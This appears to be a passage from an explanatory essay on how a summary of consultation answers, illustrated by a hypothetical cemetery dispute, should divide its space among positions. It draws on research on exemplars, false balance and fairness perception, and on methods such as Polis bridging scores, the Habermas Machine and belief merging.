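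Many systems first search a large collection for the texts most relevant to a question and give only those to the model, so even a clear instruction can't restore views that the search left out. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, point out that this search can return mostly majority views. The summary may then omit a large minority's views even if every sentence in it is accurate. The *WARP* method selects texts so that the mix of opinions matches the whole collection. On hotel and car reviews and posts from a forum for Amazon sellers, it reduced the mismatch by at least 43%. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) similarly recommends giving the model a sample that matches the full distribution of opinions, because models tend to overweight majority views when nobody controls the mix.

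People who evaluate summaries also need to know which norm to apply. Thakur and colleagues had five language models judge answers based on their selection method, which matches how common each view is, and on another that spreads its choices across the range of opinions. When the judges considered whether an answer reflected how common each view was, the matching method scored 8 percentage points higher. When they considered only whether it mentioned every view, the two methods scored about the same. A council that compares summarizers without telling the judges its norm may choose one that follows a different norm.

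## What readers infer from emphasis

A council member reading the cemetery summary can see how long each section is but probably doesn't know which norm set the lengths. If she assumes that more popular views get more space, only a summary that follows the headcount norm will give her the right idea of how many residents hold each view. The table shows what she would conclude if she took each position's share of the words as its share of the 100 residents.

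| Position | Actual number | Equal space | Summed intensity | Mean intensity | Argument rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build | 60 | 25 | 46 | 14 | 18 |
| B: promise to families | 10 | 25 | 23 | 43 | 29 |
| C: green space | 25 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 21 |
| D: build with consent | 5 | 25 | 6 | 24 | 32 |

If the lengths were based on mean intensity, she would think 62 residents want to keep the cemetery (B and C together), when only 35 do. If they were based on argument ratings, she would think D, the smallest group, was the largest.

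Few readers would count words like this, but many may do something similar without noticing. A researcher quoted in *‘Fuel to the fire’*, a news item from the Australian National University, says equal exposure makes it sound as if each view has equal evidence and equal numbers of people behind it. Experiments on news reports have measured how strong such impressions are and what weakens them.

### Quoted individuals and stated majorities

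News reports often quote a few individuals to illustrate an issue. Researchers call these people *exemplars* and call figures about the whole group *base-rate information*. In *The utility of exemplars in persuasive communications* (1994), Brosius and Bathelt varied the two separately, using reports that stated which view most people held and quoted individuals who sometimes matched that majority and sometimes contradicted it. If readers relied on the stated majority, the mix of quotations would barely affect their estimates of public opinion.

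In *Do Third-Person Perceptions Amplify Exemplification Effects?*, Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013) estimated the effect of the quotations at 0.49 to 1.09 standard deviations, depending on the topic. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

An earlier experiment by Zillmann, Perkins and Sundar (1992) found the same pattern with a question of fact. Their article stated that a third of the people on a certain diet had regained weight. It then described individual dieters, of whom a third, half or all had regained weight, depending on the version. Readers tended to forget the stated figure and judge by the dieters they had read about. Council members who read a summary weeks before they vote might do the same.

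*What Vox Pops Say and How That Matters* tested this on television news with 2,175 people in Flanders. Each person watched a news item of about a minute on whether the government should invest in highways or bicycle highways. In every clip, four passers-by all favored the same side. Viewers then rated their own preference and that of most Flemings on a scale from 1 (strongly for bicycle highways) to 7 (strongly for highways).

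| Viewers' rating | Passers-by favored bicycles | Passers-by favored cars | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What most Flemings prefer | 4.04 | 4.98 | about 0.65 |
| What the viewer prefers | 2.74 | 3.26 | about 0.28 |

Four strangers therefore moved people's estimates of public opinion by almost a point, and their own opinions by half a point. Some of the passers-by gave an explicit opinion, such as that the government should invest in highways first. Others only described an experience, such as falling off a bike because of a hole in the path. Explicit opinions moved estimates of public opinion by 1.17 points, and personal experiences moved them by 0.72. If this holds for written summaries, a paragraph about what the town told one family would inflate B's apparent support less than several quotations demanding that the graves stay would.

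Some viewers heard a warning, recommended by broadcasters' guidelines, that the interviews were "non-representative". It made no measurable difference, although about three quarters of the people in a separate check had understood it. The warning gave viewers a reason to discount the interviews but no better figure to use instead. Similarly, the phrase "60 of the 100 people who responded" is accurate but may not stop readers from assuming that 60% of the town agrees.

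The time each view gets also matters. In an experiment by Perry and Gonzenbach (1997), viewers who saw interviews with people on both sides gave estimates that leaned toward the side with more airtime.

Pooled results from three decades of such experiments suggest that quotations most clearly affect judgments like these, about what the public thinks or how common something is. The overall effect is less robust once the analysis accounts for many of the measurements coming from the same studies, so the largest early figures may be too high.

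Base-rate information also affects readers' judgments. *The persuasive effects of statistical evidence in the presence of exemplars* (2000) kept the quotations the same and varied the statistics, and judgments changed substantially. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined studies of persuasion and found that statistics persuade people more than anecdotes do when a topic doesn't engage their emotions much, for instance because it affects someone else. Most council members have no relatives in the cemetery, which should make the numbers more persuasive to them, although B's angry letters may reduce that effect.

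### Percentages and arguments

Summaries consist mostly of arguments, so it matters more what readers infer from the balance of arguments when they also have figures. Zerback, Koch and Krämer (2015), in *Thinking of Others*, tested this with a made-up newspaper article about extending a railway line near Cologne. The final sample was 1,351 people from elsewhere, who each read one of 12 versions. The article said that 74% of Cologne's citizens opposed the extension, said that 52% did, or did not mention public opinion. It also contained two arguments for the extension, two against, all four or none.

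When readers estimated what Cologne's citizens currently thought, the poll explained 38% of the variation in their answers and the arguments explained 2%. When they predicted the result of a future referendum, the poll explained 27% and the arguments 7%. The arguments mattered most for these predictions if the poll was close or missing. Without a poll, readers rated the likelihood of rejection at 3.45 out of 5 if they saw only arguments against the extension and 2.31 if they saw only arguments in favor.

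Clear percentages can therefore largely stop readers from judging a view's popularity by the balance of arguments. A council that wants to give D 100 words can do so with less risk of misleading readers about its popularity, provided the summary also states that five people hold it.

Gunther and Christen had earlier found the opposite: the slant of an article outweighed what it said about public opinion. But as Zerback and colleagues point out, that article mentioned public opinion only briefly and in words, such as "most Americans" or "very few Americans". The Cologne article gave percentages in the text and repeated them in a bar chart. The two experiments differ in more than one way, so comparing them can't show whether the numbers or their prominence made the difference.

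Outside the laboratory, numbers may also have little influence on how popular people think a view is. *Who's Hot and Who's Not* analyzed a representative survey from before the 2013 German election. People's impressions of each party's popularity were closely related to the media slant they perceived and to the opinions of people around them, but not to the poll results they remembered. Polls were, however, the best predictor of how well people expected the parties to do in the election.

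Emphasis may persuade even a reader who gets the numbers right. In the Cologne experiment, the arguments strongly affected readers' own opinions of the railway (a standardized effect of 0.42), while the difference between a clear and a close poll result had much less effect (0.10). Readers also tended to assume that others shared their opinion, so the arguments had a small indirect effect on their estimates of public support. These readers knew little about the railway beforehand, so council members who have argued about the cemetery for years would probably be harder to persuade.

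Whether this influence is a problem depends on the norm. Supporters of equal space and of the reasons norm want the council to weigh the arguments, so they should welcome it. Under the headcount norm it is a side effect, because A's 240 words are supposed to reflect how many people want to build but also give A more opportunity to persuade. Repeating A's case could add to this, since the research ANU describes found that repeated claims about climate change seemed truer, even to people who could later identify that a claim supported the other side.

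### False balance with the numbers in view

The best-known worry about equal space comes from science reporting, where a journalist may quote one expert on each side even when nearly all experts agree. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) asked whether this misleads readers who also know exactly how many experts are on each side.

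In his first three experiments, American online workers saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided about the other five. Participants estimated each film's overall score on a review website, from 0 to 100. Some saw only the counts, while others also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review. In the second and third experiments, another group read excerpts from two typical reviews instead.

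| Experiment | People | Good films: counts only | Good films: counts and opposed excerpts | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 184 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 0.29 |
| Second | 275 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 0.35 |
| Third | 281 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 0.59 |

The effect size measures, in standard deviations, how much less clearly people distinguished the good films from the divisive ones after reading the opposed excerpts. The effect was larger in the third experiment, probably because participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score and so paid more attention to the excerpts. Readers of a consultation summary also spend most of their time on the prose and only a moment on the figures.

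The estimated scores dropped by no more than five points, but people's general impression changed much more. In the third experiment, participants who had read opposed excerpts rated the critics' agreement about 1.1 standard deviations lower than those who had seen only counts. Some of the participants who read excerpts may have been thinking of those excerpts rather than all the reviews.

In a fourth experiment, 393 people each read one statement and the percentages of a real panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments made people see less agreement on the two statements that most of the economists accepted, but made little difference on the two that divided the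 panel. They also made people less likely to think there was enough agreement on the first two to guide government policy. These effects were small, accounting for about 2% to 3% of the variation.

Koehler asked participants to rate the level of agreement, estimate the chance that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion, and predict how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. The comments affected the ratings and the estimated chance, which was one of the two numerical measures, even though everyone could see the exact percentages. They had no statistically clear effect on the predictions.

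A council member may likewise read that 60 of 100 residents want to build and still feel that the town is hopelessly split. If that makes her reluctant to act, equal space helps the residents who want to leave the cemetery alone.

The order of the comments also had one effect. Participants who read the supporting economist first were more willing to use the panel's opinion to guide policy (3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.87). Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no clear difference.

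### Correcting the impression

Some researchers recommend *weight-of-evidence statements*, which tell readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Estimates did not drop among people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, the researchers concluded that such a statement can protect a consensus while letting fringe voices be heard.

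This can fit with the seemingly conflicting finding that opposed comments distort impressions even when readers have exact numbers, if a statement of consensus raises people's estimates and opposed comments lower them. All of Koehler's participants had the numbers, so his comparison shows only how much the comments lowered their estimates.

Other studies mostly support telling readers how experts are divided, though they disagree about how much it helps. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that this reduced the uncertainty that conflicting claims can create. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, information about the consensus protected readers from a falsely balanced article better than anything else the researchers tried. Warning people in advance that such articles can mislead also worked. But an earlier study by van der Linden and colleagues found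 that misinformation canceled the benefit of consensus information, perhaps because the misinformation attacked the consensus directly.

### From expert consensus to public support

Only part of this research carries over to a dispute about values. When 97% of climate scientists agree, their agreement is evidence about the climate, and an article that makes them look divided misleads readers about the science too. In the cemetery dispute, the writer has no split among experts to use in deciding how much room B should get, so giving B 100 words can't be false balance in the sense of overstating its evidence.

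It can still overstate B's support, because the number of residents who hold each view is a matter of fact, and a reader who thinks B has as many supporters as A is wrong. The experiments apply fairly well here, because many of them were about opinions rather than facts. The passers-by in Flanders were discussing what the government should spend money on, and the critics were judging films. But opinions about films and railways are less personal than opinions about a family's graves, and Koehler avoided topics on which people were likely to have strong views.

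The correction also needs different wording. "Most experts reject this claim" properly lowers a reader's confidence in the claim, whereas "most residents reject this view" should change only her estimate of the view's popularity. She may also take it as a reason to dismiss the view. In the Cologne experiment, readers' own opinions moved slightly toward the majority when the poll showed a clear result, so someone who wants the council to consider D on its merits could reasonably worry about this effect. Leaving the number out is worse, because readers can then judge a view's support only by the length of its section. The writer can reduce the risk by giving the count without comment, as in "five of the 100 residents", and avoiding phrases such as "only a handful".

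### Do fair summaries look fair?

A council may also care whether readers think a summary is fair. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) compared readers' judgments with a formal fairness rule. They took 50 tweets about the 2016 US election, split almost evenly among pro-Republican, pro-Democratic and neutral ones, and 50 about the MeToo movement, half by men and half by women. An algorithm selected 15-tweet summaries with different degrees of bias. The election summaries ranged from no pro-Republican tweets to no pro-Democratic ones, and the MeToo summaries from no tweets by men to 14 by men.

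Six people aged 18 to 30, who knew both topics well, read all 50 tweets in each set and listed every distinct opinion. They then rated each summary from "very fair" to "very unfair" and gave their reasons. Nobody told them who had written the tweets.

For the election, their ratings largely followed the rule, and most readers called the balanced summaries very fair and the lopsided ones very unfair. For MeToo, the ratings were unrelated to the shares of tweets by men and women. The readers could apparently tell a tweet's political side from its text but not its author's gender, and they mainly judged the MeToo summaries by whether the various opinions appeared. A summary can therefore follow a fairness rule exactly and still look unfair if the rule protects groups that readers can't identify.

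Shandilya and colleagues then had the same six people rate how well each summary represented each opinion on their list, and calculated how unequal these ratings were. The more unequal the ratings, the more people had called the summary very unfair, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.94. These readers seem to have wanted something like equal space for opinions. But they had just listed those opinions, which probably encouraged them to check for each one.

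The study can't show whether readers prefer equal space to headcount, because the groups were the same size in the original tweets and both norms required nearly the same summary. In a better test, readers would see a lopsided set, such as the cemetery answers, and compare a summary that gives B 40 words with one that gives it 100.

The six readers also had an advantage over council members because they had read everything the summaries were based on. Someone who sees only the summary can't notice that a position is missing, and may think four sections of equal length are fair. Approval from such readers is weak evidence that a summary represents the residents well.

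### "A few" or "10 of 100"

Suppose the writer gives B 100 words so that the council can understand what the town promised and why it matters. Is it enough to begin with "a few residents", or must the summary state the number?

The evidence favors giving the number over using words such as "most" or "a few". "Most" could mean 51 residents or 95, and "a few" could describe B's ten, D's five or a lone proposal with two supporters. In Gunther and Christen's experiment, such brief phrases influenced readers less than the article's slant did, while in the Cologne experiment percentages influenced them more than slant. Koehler also cites a 2015 study by Kortenkamp and Basten, in which describing an expert as "one of the few who disagrees" did not fully correct the false impression of balance. This weakens Li and colleagues' suggestion that AI summarizers can use such words instead of giving popular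 views more space. None of these studies compared words and numbers while keeping everything else the same, so it is less clear how much the number alone adds.

How the figures are presented probably matters as well. The Cologne article repeated its percentages in a chart. In another experiment Koehler describes, figures about scientists' views on vaccines did more to offset the effect of false balance on readers' beliefs when they appeared with a photograph of one or more of the scientists. In the cemetery summary, the writer could open with a bar chart of the four positions and repeat each position's count at the start of its section, so that a reader who skips to B still learns that ten people hold it.

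Exact numbers should reduce errors about how many people hold a view, but they may not remove the impression that the town is evenly divided. The writer can address that impression by stating near the top that 60 residents want to build, five would accept building if the descendants consent, and 35 want to keep the cemetery. Koehler suggests testing whether presenting comments in proportion to each side's numbers would reduce the distortion. If it did, that would support the headcount norm for choosing quotations, even if each position gets the same amount of explanation.

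The council can also test a draft before using it. A few colleagues who haven't seen the answers could read it and, a day later, estimate how many of the 100 residents hold each position and how divided the town is. If they estimate that a third of the town holds B, the numbers need to be more prominent. If they get the numbers right but describe the town as evenly divided, the writer should check the quotations and the opening paragraph before cutting B's explanation.

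## Rules that combine the norms

The norms divide the cemetery summary's 400 words very differently. The last row of the table combines two norms. Rows may not add up to exactly 400 because of rounding.

| Rule | A: build (60 people) | B: promise to families (10) | C: green space (25) | D: build with consent (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 240 | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| Equal space | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
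| Summed intensity | 182 | 91 | 101 | 25 |
| Mean intensity | 57 | 171 | 76 | 95 |
| Argument rating | 71 | 114 | 86 | 129 |
| Half equal, half headcount | 170 | 70 | 100 | 60 |

C's share hardly depends on the rule, staying between 76 and 101 words. The other three vary a lot. A gets 57 to 240 words, B gets 40 to 171, and D gets 20 to 129.

If the writer starts with whichever position gets the most space, the opening sentence also depends on the norm. By headcount, it might be "Most of the residents who answered want to build homes on the cemetery site." By mean intensity, it might be "The residents who care most say the town promised families that the graves would stay." By argument rating, it might be "The best-argued proposal is to build only if the descendants consent." No position is largest under equal space, so the writer might begin with "Residents hold four different views on moving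 the cemetery." Each sentence is accurate, but a council member who read no further would get a different idea of what residents think from each one.

### A guaranteed minimum

One way to combine norms is to divide part of the summary equally and the rest by headcount. If the two parts are the same size, each position gets 50 words from the equal part. The headcount part adds 120 words for A, 20 for B, 50 for C and 10 for D. D ends up with 60 words, enough for its condition and a reason, and A still has more than twice as much space as B.

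The European Parliament allocates its seats in a similar way. Every member state has at least six seats, and larger states have more seats but fewer per person. A German member represents roughly nine times as many people as a Maltese member.

In general, if f is the fraction of the summary that the writer divides equally and n is the number of positions,

share of position j = f/n + (1 − f) × (number who hold j / number of residents)

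This rule is the headcount norm when f = 0 and the equal-space norm when f = 1. Each increase of 0.1 in f moves six words from A to B and eight from A to D. C always gets 100 words because a quarter of the residents hold it.

The formula doesn't determine f. Setting f to one half, which may look neutral, gives A only 43% of the summary when 60% of residents hold A. Someone who thinks a majority's view should fill most of the summary would set f below about 0.29. The 80% rule for proportional summaries requires A to keep at least 192 words, so f can be at most about 0.34. At that value, D gets 47 words.

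The writer could instead start from what the council needs to understand. If D's holders need 50 words to state their condition and the reason for it, f has to be 0.375. This justifies a particular fraction better than saying that half sounds fair. But the writer has still decided that explaining D's reason is worth about 50 of A's words, and A's holders may disagree.

Another kind of guarantee adds words only to positions that would otherwise fall below the minimum. With a minimum of 50 words, B and D get 50 each, and A and C divide the other 300 by headcount, so A gets 212 and C gets 88. A loses 28 words instead of 70, but C loses 12 instead of none.

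A minimum also rewards people for splitting positions, as equal space does. If ten extra residents each made a proposal that no one else supported, together they would get 161 words under the half-and-half rule, compared with 286 under equal space and 36 by headcount.

### Due weight at Wikipedia and the BBC

Large publishers often give editors principles instead of a formula and leave the division of space to their judgment. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should represent significant views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". They should judge proportion by how prominent each view is in reliable published sources, not by how common it is among the public. Like the definition of emphasis used here, the policy covers more than length, since a view can also get too much weight through detail, placement or images. Views that only a tiny minority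 holds generally don't belong in an article about the wider subject.

The policy combines counting with a judgment of quality. It considers how many sources support a view, but counts only sources with a reputation for checking facts. This suits scientific questions, because agreement among experts is evidence about the answer.

It suits the cemetery less well. Suppose local newspapers and historians have published six reliable pieces about the promise to the families, three that argue for homes and one about green space. If prominence meant the number of pieces, B would get 240 words, A 120, C 40 and D none. The historians may know best what the town promised, but that doesn't make them experts on whether a promise matters more than homes. Earlier wording of the policy also let editors present views in proportion to their support among the people concerned, which would again mean counting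 residents.

Editors also have to agree on what the sources support. A 2012 study of Wikipedia's edit wars found that they often ended because one side was larger, people were exhausted or someone stepped in from outside, not because of the merits of the arguments. A policy against counting supporters may therefore not stop editors from winning by numbers.

BBC television and radio must follow *Section Five* of the broadcasting code of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. It requires "due impartiality", where "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and the program, but not "an equal division of time". On major controversies, broadcasters must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give them due weight.

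Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), a draft released for consultation in July, would apply similar rules to the BBC's articles and social media posts. It says that due impartiality doesn't require an equal division of "focus" either, which is a useful addition because text has no airtime to measure.

The draft's election rule is more specific about how to combine norms. In deciding how much coverage each party gets, the BBC must consider that party's past or current support, and also whether any party or independent candidate deserves coverage for having "significant views and perspectives". In the cemetery case, this would mean starting from the headcount and then asking whether D deserves more than 20 words. Unlike the guaranteed minimum, the rule doesn't determine how many more.

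B might be "significant" because its holders have a lot at stake, C because a quarter of the residents support it, and D because its argument is good. An editor can therefore apply any of the four norms under the same rule, and two careful editors may divide the space differently. But editors can also respond to facts that no formula covers. Readers can't calculate whether the BBC followed the rule, but they can complain, and Ofcom normally publishes an explanation when it finds a breach. A council that preferred judgment to a formula would need a similar way for residents to challenge the result.

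### Bridging

*Bridging* rules favor statements that people from opposing groups accept. X uses one to choose which Community Notes (user-written fact checks) to display. Hafid and colleagues explain that supporters hope drawing attention to such statements will reduce pointless conflict and help people cooperate.

Polis, an online discussion platform, uses a bridging score called *group-informed consensus*. Participants agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements, and software groups people who vote alike. The score is the share of each group that agrees with a statement, multiplied together:

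group-informed consensus = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_g

where p_1 is the share of the first group that agrees and g is the number of groups. (Polis also adjusts the shares slightly so that a statement with few votes doesn't get an extreme score.) Because the formula multiplies the shares, one group's rejection is enough to give a statement a low score. Hafid and colleagues used a stricter version, which scores a statement only by its approval in the group that likes it least.

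Suppose the cemetery votes produce two groups, A's 60 holders and the other 40 residents. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Statement | Agree in group of 60 | Agree in group of 40 | Total | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build homes on the cemetery site | 60 (100%) | 4 (10%) | 64 | 0.10 |
| Leave the graves where they are | 6 (10%) | 36 (90%) | 42 | 0.09 |
| Ask the families before deciding | 33 (55%) | 28 (70%) | 61 | 0.39 |
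| Find more land for homes in the town | 54 (90%) | 32 (80%) | 86 | 0.72 |

The option of asking the families scores almost four times as high as building on the site, although it has fewer supporters. The rule uses headcount within each group but gives the groups equal influence whatever their size. If the second group had four members instead of 40 and agreed at the same rates, every score would be the same.

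This equality helps only people who form a group of their own. The five people who hold D make up an eighth of the second group, so they can't change its approval of a statement by more than 12.5 percentage points. If the software put them in a separate group, they could block a statement as effectively as the 60 who hold A.

A summary based on the two highest scores would report that residents want more homes and think the council should ask the families first. It would omit the dispute the council has to settle, in which 64 residents agree with building on the cemetery and 42 agree with leaving the graves where they are. Hafid and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can flatten conflicts like this and erase minority views.

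Bridging is more useful for finding a first step. The council could look for other land next week without angering anyone much. If the summary has a section on what residents agree about, a bridging score is a good way to choose what goes in it, as long as another section describes the disagreement. To calculate the score, the council needs votes on individual statements, which 100 written answers don't provide.

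### The Habermas Machine

Bridging can only select statements that someone has already written. The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for groups who disagree, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the UK voting age to 16, usually in groups of about five. The process has five steps:

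1. Each person writes their opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a draft.
5. The participants criticize that draft, and the system uses their critiques to write and choose a revised statement.

The simulated election treats people equally by giving each person one ranking. But its voting rule, the Schulze method, always chooses a draft if more than half the group ranks it first. If the 60 people who hold view A all preferred the same draft, it would win however everyone else ranked the drafts. Only the critiques and what the drafts include can protect view B.

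The researchers examined how much the majority's and the minority's texts influenced the statements. In the first round, each side's influence was roughly proportional to its size. After the critiques, the minority had more influence than its share of the group, so a lone dissenter in a group of five would have more than a fifth of the influence. Perhaps people who dislike a draft write more about it. If so, the second round adds something like the intensity norm to a process that began with a headcount.

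Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and the revised statements to the first ones. However, these results don't show that the process would protect D. D's holders are 5% of the residents, a much smaller share than one dissenter in a group of five (20%). The researchers also measured influence by comparing the meanings of texts, so a statement could score well for including the minority's concerns without explaining the reasons for them.

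The system also aims to find a statement that people will endorse, whereas a council may need to read a description of a conflict even if nobody wants to endorse it. The second model could also treat people unequally if it predicts some of their rankings less accurately, for example because they write in nonstandard English or explain themselves poorly.

An earlier version combined predicted approval scores instead of rankings. The designers could weight everyone's score equally or count only the score of the person who liked a statement least. Scores show how strongly people feel, but combining them assumes that strength of feeling is comparable between people, and it rewards exaggeration. Rankings avoid both problems by leaving out how strongly people feel.

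### Belief merging

*Belief merging* also requires a choice between considering everyone equally and protecting the person who disagrees most. It settles the collective view before a language model writes the summary. In the version that Aghaebe and colleagues tested on film reviews in January 2026, each critic c has a score from 0 to 1 on up to seven aspects of a film, such as plot and pacing. A possible description w of the film rates each aspect as 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The distance between the two is

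d(w, c) = |w_1 − c_1| + |w_2 − c_2| + … + |w_7 − c_7|

leaving out any aspects the critic didn't mention. The program adds up the distances from a description to all the critics and chooses the description with the smallest total.

Each aspect adds separately to this total, so the program can choose the best verdict on each aspect separately. If all the scores are 0 or 1, the best verdict is the majority's, so minimizing the total means applying majority rule to each aspect, unless the writer adds constraints that link the aspects.

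In the cemetery case, suppose the council reduces each answer to a yes or no on three questions: whether to build homes on the site, whether the families must consent to any change, and whether part of the site should be green space. The distance between a description and a resident is the number of questions on which they differ. The table compares two descriptions.

| Position | People | Build, consent, green space | Distance from "yes, no, no" | Distance from "yes, no, yes" |
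|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Yes, no, no | 0 | 1 |
| B | 10 | No, yes, yes | 3 | 2 |
| C | 25 | No, no, yes | 2 | 1 |
| D | 5 | Yes, yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| Total for all residents | 100 | | 85 | 115 |
| Largest distance | | | 3 | 2 |

"Yes, no, no" has the smallest total of any description. It is exactly A's view, and it contradicts B's holders on every question.

Minimizing the largest distance instead protects the residents whose views are furthest from the summary. No description is within one answer of every resident's view, but some are within two. If the writer also excludes descriptions with neither homes nor green space, because the site has to be used for something, "yes, no, yes" and "yes, yes, yes" tie for best. Averaging them, as Aghaebe and colleagues do with ties, would produce a summary in which residents want homes with some green space and have mixed views about consent.

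None of the 100 residents holds that view. It might be a good compromise for the council to consider, but it would be a false report of what people wrote. The rule also ignores how many residents hold each view. If 99 held A and one held B, that one resident would still shift the description away from A. Hafid and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they measured representation across political groups by using the median group's result, so that one badly represented group could not dominate the measure.

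The film experiment used only the smallest-total rule, so it provides no evidence about protecting the most distant critic. The researchers compared belief merging with giving a model all the reviews of a film and asking it to combine them. Another model then rated the summaries. The table shows the ratings, out of 10, for how clearly the summaries expressed the critics' disagreements.

| Model | Model combined the reviews | Program merged the verdicts first |
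|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Belief merging made the results more consistent and greatly helped the two Llama models, partly by avoiding complete failures. Both Llama models sometimes wrote instructions or code instead of a summary. Belief merging made little difference for the Qwen models, and GPT-5, the most capable model tested, did worse with it. Ratings of how well the summaries reflected how common each opinion was followed the same pattern.

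The method also removes information that a summary of a disagreement needs. Except in a tie, the writing model receives only a merged verdict of good or bad on each aspect. If 60% of critics liked the pacing, the model receives the verdict that the pacing was good and nothing about the other 40%. In the published examples for the film *The Words*, the belief-merging summaries praised the performances and criticized the plot, but none mentioned that critics disagreed about any single aspect. GPT-5's summary of the full reviews did report some praise for the film's look and actors amid mostly negative reviews.

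A council could fix this by giving the writing model the number of residents on each side of every question, along with the merged answer. It should also remember that these were film reviews, and a film divides naturally into parts, such as pacing, that critics can disagree about. Someone who thinks a promise to the dead rules out building may not see consent and green space as separate questions.

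### Choosing the norm by purpose

Instead of mixing the norms, the council could choose one according to what the summary is for.

| Purpose | Norm | Position with the most space |
|---|---|---|
| Report how much support each view has | Headcount | A |
| Inform a discussion of the arguments | Equal space | None |
| Warn of serious harm | Intensity | B by mean intensity, A by summed intensity |
| Advise the council what to do | Reasons | D |

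This proposal explains why each norm seems right in some cases and wrong in others. For example, a council needs to know how many people oppose an unpopular plan if it wants to know whether the plan could survive an election, but it needs to understand every objection if it is about to debate the plan.

Equal space suits its purpose well, more so than the other norms suit theirs. A writer doesn't need 240 words about A to report levels of support, because one sentence can give the numbers for all four positions. The rest of the summary can then be used for something else, though emphasis may still affect how divided the town seems to readers.

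Mean intensity is a poor guide to harm because it counts conviction as much as personal stakes, and a group's low average can hide some members' urgent needs. To warn the council properly, the writer would have to list the people each choice could hurt, whatever their position, and describe what they could lose.

The reasons norm fits a recommendation well, but a summary of residents' answers is a different kind of document. If an official thinks D has the best argument, the official should tell the council that this is an opinion. Giving D more space in a summary that looks neutral would hide that.

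The purpose is also open to dispute. People who hold view A can argue that the council asked for opinions to find out what the town wants, while people who hold view B can argue that it asked so that anyone facing a serious loss would be heard. Both accounts are reasonable, and each favors the people who give it. An official who already wants the homes may also find it natural to describe the summary as a report of public support.

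The law sometimes limits which rule a summary can follow. English courts require public bodies to hold consultations while their plans can still change, and to consider the responses conscientiously. A tally of supporters would probably not meet the second requirement, because officials can't conscientiously consider an argument they haven't read. Equal space, a guaranteed minimum of space for each view, or full reasons for every position could all meet it.

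The council can also agree on the purpose before it collects any answers. Nobody then knows exactly which positions will come up or how many people will hold them, so it is harder to choose a purpose to get a particular result. In a small town, though, people may guess correctly that most residents want homes.

### Publishing the rule or several summaries

If people can't agree on the purpose, the council can at least publish the rule it used. One or two sentences at the top may be enough: "Each position gets about 100 words, however many residents hold it. Each section starts with the number of residents who hold that position." Readers then know that length doesn't measure support, and residents who object to the rule can see exactly what it is.

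When the BBC plans to achieve impartiality over several linked programs instead of within each one, Ofcom normally requires it to make this clear to the audience. What counts as due impartiality also depends on how clearly a broadcaster signals its approach. A program that openly presents one person's view has more freedom than one that appears neutral, although it must still meet other requirements.

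For others to check the division, the council would have to publish the name of the norm, the list of positions, the number of people who hold each one, and any intensity ratings, argument ratings or mixing fraction. If a language model wrote the summary, the council would also have to publish the prompt and the model's name. Anyone could then recalculate the shares and see how much the result depends on a disputed choice. A published rule can still be unfair. If the council announced that it would ignore anyone who had moved away, the descendants would still have a good reason to object.

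People can exploit a rule they know in advance. They can organize letter campaigns under the headcount norm, split a view into several positions under equal space, exaggerate under the intensity norm and polish their answers with AI under the reasons norm. But if the council announces the rule only afterwards, residents may suspect that it tried several and kept the one it liked. The council could record the rule with an independent auditor before the consultation opens and publish the rule with the summary. This would reduce both problems, although residents might reasonably want to know how the council will use their answers before they write them.

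The other option is to publish several summaries. The council could ask for one that divides space by headcount and one that divides it equally. If council members reach the same decision after reading either one, the choice of norm matters less than people feared. If they don't, they know what they need to discuss. A language model can write the extra versions quickly, but people still have to check them. Four 400-word summaries also add up to 1,600 words, and busy council members may read only the one that supports what they already think.

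One summary with separate parts would avoid that. It could begin with the four headcounts in a small table, then use 60 words to explain each position, 80 to describe who could suffer serious harm and 80 to assess the main arguments. Every council member would read the same 400 words and could see what each part was for. The writer would still have to decide that explaining the positions deserves three times as much space as describing the harm.
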